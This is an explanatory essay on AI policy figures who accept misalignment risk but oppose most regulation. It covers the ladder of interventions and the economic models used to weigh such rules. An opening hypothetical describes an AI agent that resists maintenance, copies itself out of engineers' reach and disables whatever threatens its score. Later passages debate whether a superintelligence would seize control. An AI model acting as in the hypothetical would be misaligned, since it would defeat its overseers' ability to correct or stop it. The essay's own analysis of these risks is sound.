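# Accepting AI Risk While Opposing Intervention: The Arguments, the Evidence and the Climate Comparison

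## What is the position, and who holds it?

Many people who work on AI policy accept that advanced AI might one day escape human control, but still oppose most of the laws and government programmes proposed to prevent it. In the United States, some have served in the White House, some sit in Congress, and others write for think tanks or work at AI companies. They give different reasons and do not all oppose the same measures.

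The danger at issue has two stages. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is doing serious harm. Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of keeping its website online. The engineers' nightly maintenance lowers the agent's score, so the agent starts to block it. This is misalignment, but it does little harm if an engineer notices and switches the agent off. The company has lost control if the agent has already copied itself to machines the engineers cannot reach and goes on disabling whatever threatens its score.

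Misalignment need not go that far. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Such a requirement would come from government.

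A person holds this position if they grant that misalignment risk is above zero but oppose a given government intervention against it. An intervention is any government measure meant to reduce catastrophic AI risk, from a disclosure rule to a ban. "Above zero" is a low standard, met both by someone who puts the risk at one in a million and by someone who puts it at one in five. A better sign that a person takes the risk seriously is that they support something, public or private, because of it. Several of the people below meet that standard, some of them barely.

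### Three views that resemble it

People who deny AI risk outright often vote the same way as people who accept it but oppose intervention. On 14 September 2026 President Trump published a string of posts dismissing fears that runaway AI threatens humanity, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg. Unlike people who think the danger is imaginary, those who accept it have a reason to want precautions with little downside, and others can argue with them about which precautions those are.

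Opposing one badly drafted bill is also different from opposing intervention in general. In October 2026 a draft federal safety bill written by Anthropic leaked, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has worried for years about AI killing everyone, was among its harshest critics. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he called the terms bad and said he would now reject a compromise of that kind even on good terms. He was not objecting to regulation as such. A year earlier, in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode* (2025), he had written that building minds smarter than humans would require some regulation at some point. A useful question for any critic of a bill is whether a redraft would win them over.

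Other people want regulation, perhaps a lot of it, but for harms AI is already causing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that the choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. A reader persuaded by this could oppose a law on loss of control and support a strict one on data centres. Such a reader disagrees with others about what regulation is for, while holders of the position dispute whether it is worth having against one particular danger.

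### The ladder of interventions

Saying that someone "opposes AI regulation" is almost meaningless without specifying which regulation. The proposals can be roughly ranked by how far each lets a government stop a developer from doing what it wants.

| Rung | What the government does | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency law | Makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Before and after release, with no power to prevent it |
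| Liability | Lets people who suffer harm sue the developer | After the harm |
| Mandatory audit | Makes developers open their models and practices to outside examiners | At set times |
| Pre-approval, also called licensing | Allows a release only once officials agree, formally or informally | Before release |
| Slowdown | Limits how fast developers may improve their models | During development |
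| Ban | Forbids developers to build systems beyond some level of ability | Before development |

Each level of intervention had a current example in 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws. From 9 December, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove negligence (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The members of Congress Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* endorses the draft's requirement for third-party audits.

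Pre-approval is harder to identify, because a government can end up with it without passing a licensing law. In June, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share certain advanced models with the government before release. Within two weeks, one critic was calling it "not voluntary at all" in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is the main text for the slowdown rung. It calls for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. The top rung is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and allow prison terms of up to 20 years.

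The order is not a ranking by cost, since a ruinous damages award can cost a company more than a light licensing requirement. Some opponents of AI regulation like liability because no official has to approve anything in advance.

Amodei's views show that whether someone holds the position depends on which rung of intervention is meant. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build AI first and the world would forgo large benefits. He therefore holds the position on a ban but not on the rung below it, where he wants a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which then speed the process further). Developers would have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that he proposes a legal wait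 of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own.

Amodei's proposals look like very little to someone higher up the ladder. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver has to stop, and that Amodei is offering to slow from 90 km/h to about 85. People lower down regard the same proposals as a power grab by a leading company.

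### Size, tractability and cost

People who accept AI risk can oppose an intervention for any of three reasons. They may think the risk is too small to justify the intervention, that the intervention wouldn't reduce the risk, or that it would sacrifice too much, including money, freedoms and other benefits.

Critics can oppose mandatory audits for different reasons. One thinks loss of control is too unlikely to justify them. Another thinks it quite likely but doubts that auditors have any test that would catch a misaligned model. A third might accept that the tests work but object that audits would hold American companies back while Chinese ones carry on. All three would vote against an audit bill, but answering one critic's objection would not persuade the other two.

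People disagree about which layer matters most. Rob Wiblin, who interviews AI researchers and policy people for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has the impression that the best single predictor of someone's views on AI governance is how plausible they find loss of control. That would make size the most important layer. This may well be true of the public debate as a whole, which includes both people who deny the risk and people who are alarmed by it. It is less true of those who accept the risk, most of whom base their arguments on tractability or cost.

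### Who holds it

Dean Ball, to whom Wiblin put this point, argues mainly from tractability. Ball spent five months in the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and at the time of the interview he was an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He told 80,000 Hours that he put the odds of a model going rogue "quite low" but not at zero, and that he worried more about a future in which AI does most of the thinking and leaves most people with little economic role. But he thought people were still far from understanding the shape of the problem, and that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that an early rule tends to persist after the reasons for it have gone.

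In June 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. The team will help the company's leaders shape policy on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded around the move, he spoke well of the transparency provisions in the state laws. He was alarmed by government testing of unreleased models under classified standards, which he saw as a step towards officials monopolising the technology. He was also open to having the Federal Trade Commission signal that it would not treat narrow coordination between companies on a slowdown as a cartel. This makes him more open to intervention than his reputation as a sceptic of regulation suggests. Ball keeps the right to publish under his own name, though his employer now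 has a stake in nearly every rule he might comment on.

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, makes a purer tractability argument. In *AI Doesn't Need a Regulator, It Needs a Referee*, he grants that a rogue AI agent "could autonomously introduce its own perils" and tells readers not to expect Congress to legislate such risks away. He calls federal versions of California's disclosure rules good first steps, but thinks they should reassure people little because tests of models are unreliable. He is unusual in accepting the lightest form of intervention while expecting little from it.

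In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make arguments about both the size of the risk and its tractability. They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is zero. They want governments to make society more resilient to many kinds of AI failure. They argue that restricting who may build powerful models would concentrate the technology in a few hands and create new points of failure. Strictly speaking, they are agnostic about the risk, so they should be included here only with that qualification.

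The economist Tyler Cowen, of George Mason University, denies that anyone can estimate the size of the risk. On his blog Marginal Revolution in March 2023, he called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and argued that such deep uncertainty was no reason to halt AI development. He wrote this before any of the state laws now in dispute existed.

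The largest group argues that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the argument in this bare form, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. But it is doubtful that he belongs in this group, since weeks earlier he had backed Amodei's idea of a coordinated slowdown.

Adam Thierer fits it better. He is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, and he called the June scheme involuntary. With Nicholas Thielman, he attacked the Sanders-Casar bill in the institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They argue that the bill would damage innovation, economic growth, national security and freedom of speech, among other things, and they cite against it a projected $10.3 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure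 between 2025 and 2032. They also point out that Sanders wants to fund public programmes from the profits of an industry he proposes to halt. Almost none of this depends on how likely misalignment is, so it is weak evidence that Thierer accepts the risk in any serious sense.

The Cato Institute, another libertarian think tank, takes a similar position. Its technology analyst Juan Londono has written most of its recent commentary on frontier AI, and he worries mainly about the state. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono 2026), he argues that officials' power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected speech. He could, however, accept a federal framework if it overrode state laws on the same subject, as he writes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*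 (Londono 2026) welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as a positive step in many ways. His November statement after the midterm elections, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026), favours light regulation that deals with "core concerns" and spares innovation.

Cato's scholars grant little of the risk. Londono wrote in the Washington Examiner that more powerful models will "inevitably carry additional risks", but those could be hacking or fraud as easily as loss of control. His colleague Huddleston (2026), in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World*, writes of balancing the risks without shutting down innovation, and her title strongly suggests that she gives innovation more weight.

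David Sacks is the most powerful person discussed here and the hardest to classify. He is a venture capitalist who was the White House's "AI and crypto czar" until March 2026 and now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In May 2025, on the *All-In* podcast he hosts with three other investors, he said that the risk of superintelligent AI developing beyond human control was not zero and deserved serious thought, according to the episode summary in Shortform's *AI Doom vs Boom* (2025). Mowshowitz, reviewing the same episode in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, also found that the hosts agreed several times that existential risk was real, but he noted that by "existential" they often meant the effect on jobs.

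Sacks has since sounded less convinced of the risk. "AI has become the new climate change," he said in June 2026, in an interview reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He saw "very little evidence" for an imminent catastrophe, though he said he was open to more. He mainly argued that America was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose the race if it set up an approval agency for AI modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. In September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fear was "becoming a panic".

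Yet he does not oppose every form of intervention. He rejects pre-approval, and he rejects an antitrust exemption that would let companies agree on a slowdown, which he calls a cartel. Constantin quotes him as telling Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier and can simply go slower if they want to. He accepts product liability. He also told Bloomberg that transparency and audit standards would be a good idea, as 凤凰网 reports, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. Nor did he reject Anthropic's leaked bill outright. In a post of 17 October, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces, he said that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". He attacked its compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which the law would apply to a model. The draft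 set it at 10^25 operations, which he thought was low enough to catch most of Silicon Valley eventually.

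## When does a real risk justify a costly rule?

A person can grant that a risk is real and still be right to oppose a rule against it. Five quantities decide the matter, and a government should adopt the rule only if

(p × f − q) × L > C

Here p is the probability of catastrophe without the rule, and f is the fraction of that probability the rule would remove. Rules can also create danger, for example by driving AI development into military programmes or less careful countries, so q is the probability of catastrophe that the rule adds. L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. C is everything given up because of the rule, from compliance costs to delayed medicines. Disputes about the size of the risk are about p and L, those about tractability are about f and q, and those about what is given up are about C.

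Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that a catastrophe has a 1% probability and would cost the equivalent of 20 years of world output. A rule that removes a tenth of that probability, and adds no danger of its own, lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit is 0.1% of 20 years' output, or 2% of one year's output. If the rule costs 0.5% of a year's output, its benefit is four times its cost. A large enough change in the catastrophe's cost, its probability, the share of that probability the rule removes, or the rule's cost would reverse the conclusion.

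| What changes | Benefit (share of one year's output) | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 0.5% | Adopt |
| p is 0.1%, not 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | Reject |
| f is 1%, not 10% | 0.2% | 0.5% | Reject |
| q is 0.1%, not zero | 0 | 0.5% | Reject |
| C is 3%, not 0.5% | 2% | 3% | Reject |

A loss of 20 years' output is arguably too low an estimate, because it gives little weight to the value people put on staying alive. American safety regulators value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If L were 180 years of output, the rule would be worth 18% of a year's output, and it would still be justified if p or f were a tenth as large, or if it cost 3%. It would not be justified if q were 0.1%. A larger L increases the danger a rule creates as much as the danger it removes, so people who think everything is at stake have the most reason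 to worry about rules that backfire.

The costs and the risk also have to cover the same period. A rule that costs 0.5% of output every year for a decade adds up to about 5% of one year's output, and it would not be justified in the original example.

### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

For a complete ban, the cost is whatever AI would have given the world. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, tried to work out how large a risk of extinction that would justify. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford who studies growth, and he assumed that AI would raise it to 10% a year, against about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. In his simplest model, each year of running the AI also carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society gets richer and less likely to survive the longer it continues, and the best moment to stop is when

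v(c) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it at about 6 for Americans today, who value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. The right side is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If growth is 10% and the risk is 1%, the right side is 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

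How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, and society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated chance of extinction is about one in three. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side of the equation falls to 5, below today's 6, and society should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature. Jones says he made up both the 1% and the 2%.

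In Jones's second model, society takes a single gamble when it adopts AI. He calculates the largest risk of extinction society should accept, so he doesn't have to guess the yearly risk.

| Curvature (γ) | Growth rises to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite at once | Growth rises to 10% and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

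These cutoffs are C / L for a ban that works perfectly, where L is the value of a future with AI and C is the part of that value lost under the ban. The ban is therefore worth having only if p is above the cutoff.

Once γ reaches 2, growth alone does little to raise the risk people would accept. Even infinite consumption adds only about two percentage points, because people are already close to the maximum well-being that consumption can provide. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more. They are the same kind of good as the lives at stake, so their value does not shrink as people get richer. With γ at 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 1.9% to 26.5%.

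In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reached a similar result about curvature in a model where the danger builds up as the economy grows. When their curvature measure is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. When it is 1 or below, the planner should tolerate far more risk, and the tolerable amount rises with faster growth.

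Jones's figures suggest that opponents of a ban would have a better argument in medicine than in the economy. Thierer's case against the Sanders-Casar bill rests partly on trillions of dollars of infrastructure spending. But many economic studies use values of γ above 1, as Jones notes, and once γ reaches 2, prosperity alone cannot justify a 10% risk, though cures for cancer and heart disease might. Extra consumption is also worth more to poorer people, so they should accept more risk than richer people. A ban that suits well-off Americans could therefore be bad for people in poor countries.

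Jones leaves out the possibility of making AI safer while waiting. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include this. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse and would set the cutoffs lower.

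### What if AI is coming anyway?

Most proposed rules would leave AI's benefits largely in place, and for these a ban is the wrong comparison. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much of national income should go towards making it less dangerous. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. That does not mean society should spend so much, because spending might achieve very little. Jones combines the two considerations in one equation:

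s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP to spend, δ is the risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With values Jones regards as cautious, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

His full calculation gives a much larger answer. He starts from a 1% risk that arrives once, ten years from now. He assumes that half of it cannot be removed, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. Neither calculation includes the value of people not yet born.

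Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran ten million simulations, drawing the risk from between zero and 2% and varying the other assumptions too. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. The proportion at zero fell to 12.8% when he let the risk go as high as 10%, so it depends more on the ranges he chose than on the world.

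The simulations with no spending show what a consistent opponent has to believe. In Jones's approximation, spending nothing is best when

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP. His starting values give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, which is 3. A risk of 0.1% instead of 1% brings the product below 1, and so does spending that works a fifth as well. Someone who argues from size can use the first route, and someone who argues from tractability can use the second. They need a factor of more than three, so mild doubts about either will not do.

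The 15.8% figure does not support any particular law. Unlike a law, money for safety research cannot drive development abroad or entrench a bad agency, and Jones's model has no equivalent of q. Nor does "spend nothing" rule out a law that costs very little. In his starting case, spending the first 1% of a year's GDP removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk, and a cheap disclosure rule might remove more risk per dollar. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, reports that he thinks spending should be far higher than it is now and that even a 1% risk justifies "economically large" action.

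### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

Jones's planner already knows the risk. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, more realistically assumes that society learns about it over time. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one that may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back.

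In a simple version of their model, a sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)N / (ρ − g_N)]

N and O are the sector's output under the new and old technologies, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current belief that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly chance that the disaster strikes if it is, and η is the chance that the sector then can't return to the old technology. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses from then on, which is the old output plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. Here d is the damage as a multiple of the new output, ρ is the discount rate, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

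Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that the technology is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. After 20 years without one, the chance falls to about 8%, and more sectors can safely switch to the technology. In their numerical example, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

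In the model, faster growth in a technology's abilities is a reason to adopt it later. The damage grows along with those abilities, so being stuck with the technology does more harm. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters less. But if the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although some caution is still worthwhile.

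Without regulation, companies adopt a new technology too early if they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology by the expected harm to others. If officials cannot set a tax for each sector, they can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the evidence improves. Under their assumptions, at least one such restriction is always better than no regulation.

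Opponents of early regulation can reasonably object that, in the model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. If people learn mainly by using AI and seeing it fail, slow adoption also slows the learning that was supposed to justify it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach society more, which could favour experiments in a few sectors. The economist Joshua Gans, of the University of Toronto, finds that in many situations legal liability after the harm works better than restrictions in advance. His argument is strong for fraud or faulty medical software but weak for loss of control, which may leave no defendant able to pay damages.

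The model is also about the use of AI, but a company could lose control of a system in its own data centre before any other business has adopted it. The model therefore supports keeping AI out of power grids for a while better than it supports requiring a licence to train an AI system.

### The cost of waiting

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did more than almost anyone to draw attention to the risk of superintelligent AI, now argues that delay could cost more lives than it saves. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building such a system to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. Without superintelligence, he supposes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to build it, people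 alive today gain years of life on average whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97%. If the technology adds only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit is 33%.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. Waiting lowers the risk at launch, but people die in the meantime who would otherwise have lived to benefit. The best delay is

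t = (1 / r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. When the formula gives zero or less, it is best to launch at once. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show a delay of about eight months for an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year. At 50%, the delay is 9.4 years. At 1%, Bostrom finds no reason to wait unless safety work is extraordinarily fast.

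This is compatible with Jones, who would spend a sixth of GDP on the same 1% risk, because Jones's spending does not delay the benefits. In Bostrom's model, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about as many percentage points as the percentage of people who would die during that year, and a 1% risk does not leave enough to cut. Together, the two results favour precautions that can be taken while development continues and count against long pauses when the risk is small.

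Bostrom's figure for deaths during a delay is too high. His model treats forty years of remaining life as a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but his own count of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Most people have decades before their risk of dying is high, so a short delay would involve perhaps a third of the deaths he assumes. Correcting this would considerably lengthen the optimal delay at a 20% risk. It would not change the answer at a 1% risk, where a year of safety work that removes a tenth of the risk lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points.

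A more basic objection is that Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls this a striking omission, given how much weight Bostrom's earlier work put on the far future. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, and he doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life. Better estimates of p would not settle these differences of value.

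Bostrom denies that his models imply any particular policy. He thinks a short pause is most useful after a superintelligent system exists but before its makers release it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. In eight scenarios with an initial risk of 20%, the best pause at that stage ranges from zero to 1.3 years. He would rather have a leading company give up some of its head start than have a government impose a moratorium, because the company's pause ends when a competitor catches up. This is close to Sacks's advice that Anthropic and OpenAI simply go slower.

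### Option value

Bostrom's preference for a pause that ends by itself reflects what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open when people expect to learn more. A rule can therefore pass the basic test and still be worse than waiting.

Suppose a law costs $1 billion a year and the government is thinking two years ahead. There is an even chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous. If it is, the law would prevent expected losses of $6 billion. After the first year, everyone finds out whether the AI is dangerous. The government can wait, pass a permanent law now, or pass a law that lapses after a year unless legislators renew it. The table gives the expected net benefit of each choice, in billions of dollars.

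| Choice | All the danger comes in year two | Two-thirds of the danger comes in year one |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then pass the law if needed | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Pass a permanent law now | 1 | 1 |
| Pass a law that lapses unless renewed | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A permanent law passes the basic test in both columns, because it prevents an expected $3 billion of losses for $2 billion. When the danger comes only in year two, waiting is still much better, because the government pays for the law only if the law proves necessary. When most of the danger comes in year one, waiting is the worst choice, because most of the harm may happen before the government knows it should have acted, and nobody could undo a loss of control.

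Option value therefore supports whichever side faces the less reversible mistake. Ball's worry about path dependence implies that the bottom row of the table does not exist, because legislators will not let a temporary law lapse. Bostrom similarly fears that a pause could become a permanent ban without anyone deciding on one. Someone who fears loss of control can reply that the top row overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that a government that has done nothing for a year can pass and enforce a law as soon as it learns of the danger. If it cannot, waiting is worth nothing in either column.

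Winter and Bullock describe the same dilemma in *Radical Optionality*. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or lose the chance to govern the technology if they act too late. They conclude that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should want governments to build up their ability to respond. Their argument is persuasive for measures that produce information or expertise, such as incident reports and a staff of competent testers, because these help a government decide whether to do more without committing it to much. It gives much less support to pre-approval, which can be hard to undo.

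But information, such as a test result, has option value only if it can change a decision. Bostrom adds imperfect safety tests to one of his models and finds that they improve the expected outcome, because developers can launch sooner if systems keep passing and later if they keep failing.

### Is this Pascal's mugging?

In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of receiving it seems worth the money. Someone who decides by multiplying probabilities and payoffs has to hand over the wallet, and another stranger could exploit the same reasoning by promising more. An opponent of AI regulation can similarly object that if L is large enough, any rule satisfies the inequality at the start of this section, however unlikely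 the danger.

The complaint is fair against some arguments. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times the value of a million lives. Häggström worries about AI far more than most people do, but he wrote in 2016 that he would be uneasy if politicians took such a claim literally. For a reduction that small to justify a rule costing 0.5% of a year's world output, the loss from a catastrophe would have to equal 500,000 years of world output. The loss could be that large only if it included the lives of a vast number of future people.

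At a risk of 1%, none of this is necessary. The rule in the original example just covers its cost if the catastrophe would wipe out five years' output. Societies already pay heavily to avoid smaller dangers. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was around 0.3%. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They also accept part of the complaint, that arguments from the far future would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and they think democratic governments cannot base policy on such arguments.

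If L is 180 years of output, the example rule breaks even at a risk of about 0.03%, which is roughly where the objection starts to matter. Above that level, the interests of people alive today can justify the rule by themselves. Far below it, supporters have to rely on the interests of future generations, and the comparison with the mugger gets stronger as the probability shrinks.

A more careful critic would apply the objection to the difference a rule makes, p × f − q, instead of to p. A 1% risk is far more likely than the mugger's promise coming true, but a bill that removes a hundred-thousandth of that risk changes the probability by only one in ten million. That is a complaint about tractability, and a supporter can answer it only by showing that the bill would remove more of the risk. A critic might also reasonably complain that the 1% is a guess, but that complaint is about the evidence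 for p rather than small probabilities.

Supporters of rapid development can also fall for Pascal's mugging, letting a tiny chance of an enormous payoff decide the question. In Jones's model, if γ is 1 or less and AI would make consumption infinite, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction, even for a one-in-a-million chance of success. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason he prefers a utility function with a ceiling.

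## How large do its holders think the risk is, and why?

Few people who hold the position put a number on the risk, but Dean Ball has. In September 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was 80% or perhaps 90%. He meant AI that is robustly better than people at every kind of intellectual work. Later that year he debated Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who wants to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In the recording, which Liron Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball put the chance of AI systems taking control of the world and killing large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that".

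Together, the two figures imply that superintelligence, once someone builds it, would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of ending that way. News that AI is improving quickly should therefore barely change Ball's estimate, because he already expects it. He doubts that a very capable AI would go on to take over successfully.

If the loss is as large as the last section's higher estimate, a rule that removes a tenth of the risk breaks even when the risk is about 0.03%. At Ball's figure of 0.01%, the rule's benefit covers about a third of its cost. Shapira repeated the figure a few minutes later as 0.1%, which would make the benefit more than three times the cost. Nobody can estimate the chance of something so unlike past events to within a factor of ten, so Ball's reasons matter more than his number. The number also matters less for cheap rules. At 0.01%, a rule that cost a hundredth as much would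 be worth having even if it removed only 0.3% of the risk. This fits Ball's record of accepting transparency rules and opposing a ban.

### Would a powerful AI trade or fight?

Ball thinks a capable AI would have little reason to attack anyone. He told 80,000 Hours that the most successful conquerors of modern times are companies. He argued that war is expensive and destroys much of what the two sides want, and that in his experience people at their smartest look for arrangements that benefit everyone. An AI that wanted resources and power would therefore do best by producing things people want to buy. This argument doesn't assume the AI shares human values. Ball said it would be hard to tell a world where alignment had succeeded from one where it had failed, because AI would be creating a lot of wealth in both.

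Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, answered a version of this argument in 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He pointed out that people and countries keep to deals when neither side can be confident of defeating the other. As an example of what can happen otherwise, he gave the European invasions of the Americas, where one side had vastly better technology. Companies pay their suppliers rather than rob them partly because the police and courts would punish theft. An AI that could disable the police and run the suppliers' factories itself would have less reason to pay.

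Ball has the better argument about the years when AI still depends on human workers to keep power stations and chip factories running, because that dependence gives it a strong reason to trade with people. Bengio's argument is stronger once AI no longer needs them, so the gains from trade may delay a conflict without preventing it.

People could also lose control of AI systems peacefully. If the systems came to own or run most of the economy by lawful means, people might no longer be able to correct them. Ball expects AI to become a force in history rather like "the market", which nobody commands. He said in the interview that he didn't know whether that would count as loss of control.

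He has since made this his main subject. In an October 2026 lecture at Harvard, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the AI industry had largely accepted that machines would take increasing control of governments and companies. He said people in the industry accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. His figure of 0.01% covers only a takeover with mass deaths, and he told Shapira that he found other bad outcomes far more plausible.

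### The limits of intelligence

Ball made his fullest case in *2023*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2026. He argues that a misaligned superintelligence would fail to take over the world even without any safeguards against it. His central idea comes from the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who calls a process computationally irreducible if no calculation can reach its result faster than the process itself. Ball imagines a dry planet that is about to get rain. No AI, however intelligent, could work out exactly where every river and lake would be in 50 years, he says. *The Power of Intelligence* gives a physical reason for such limits. Uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until it makes much larger movements unpredictable, and no amount of intelligence removes it.

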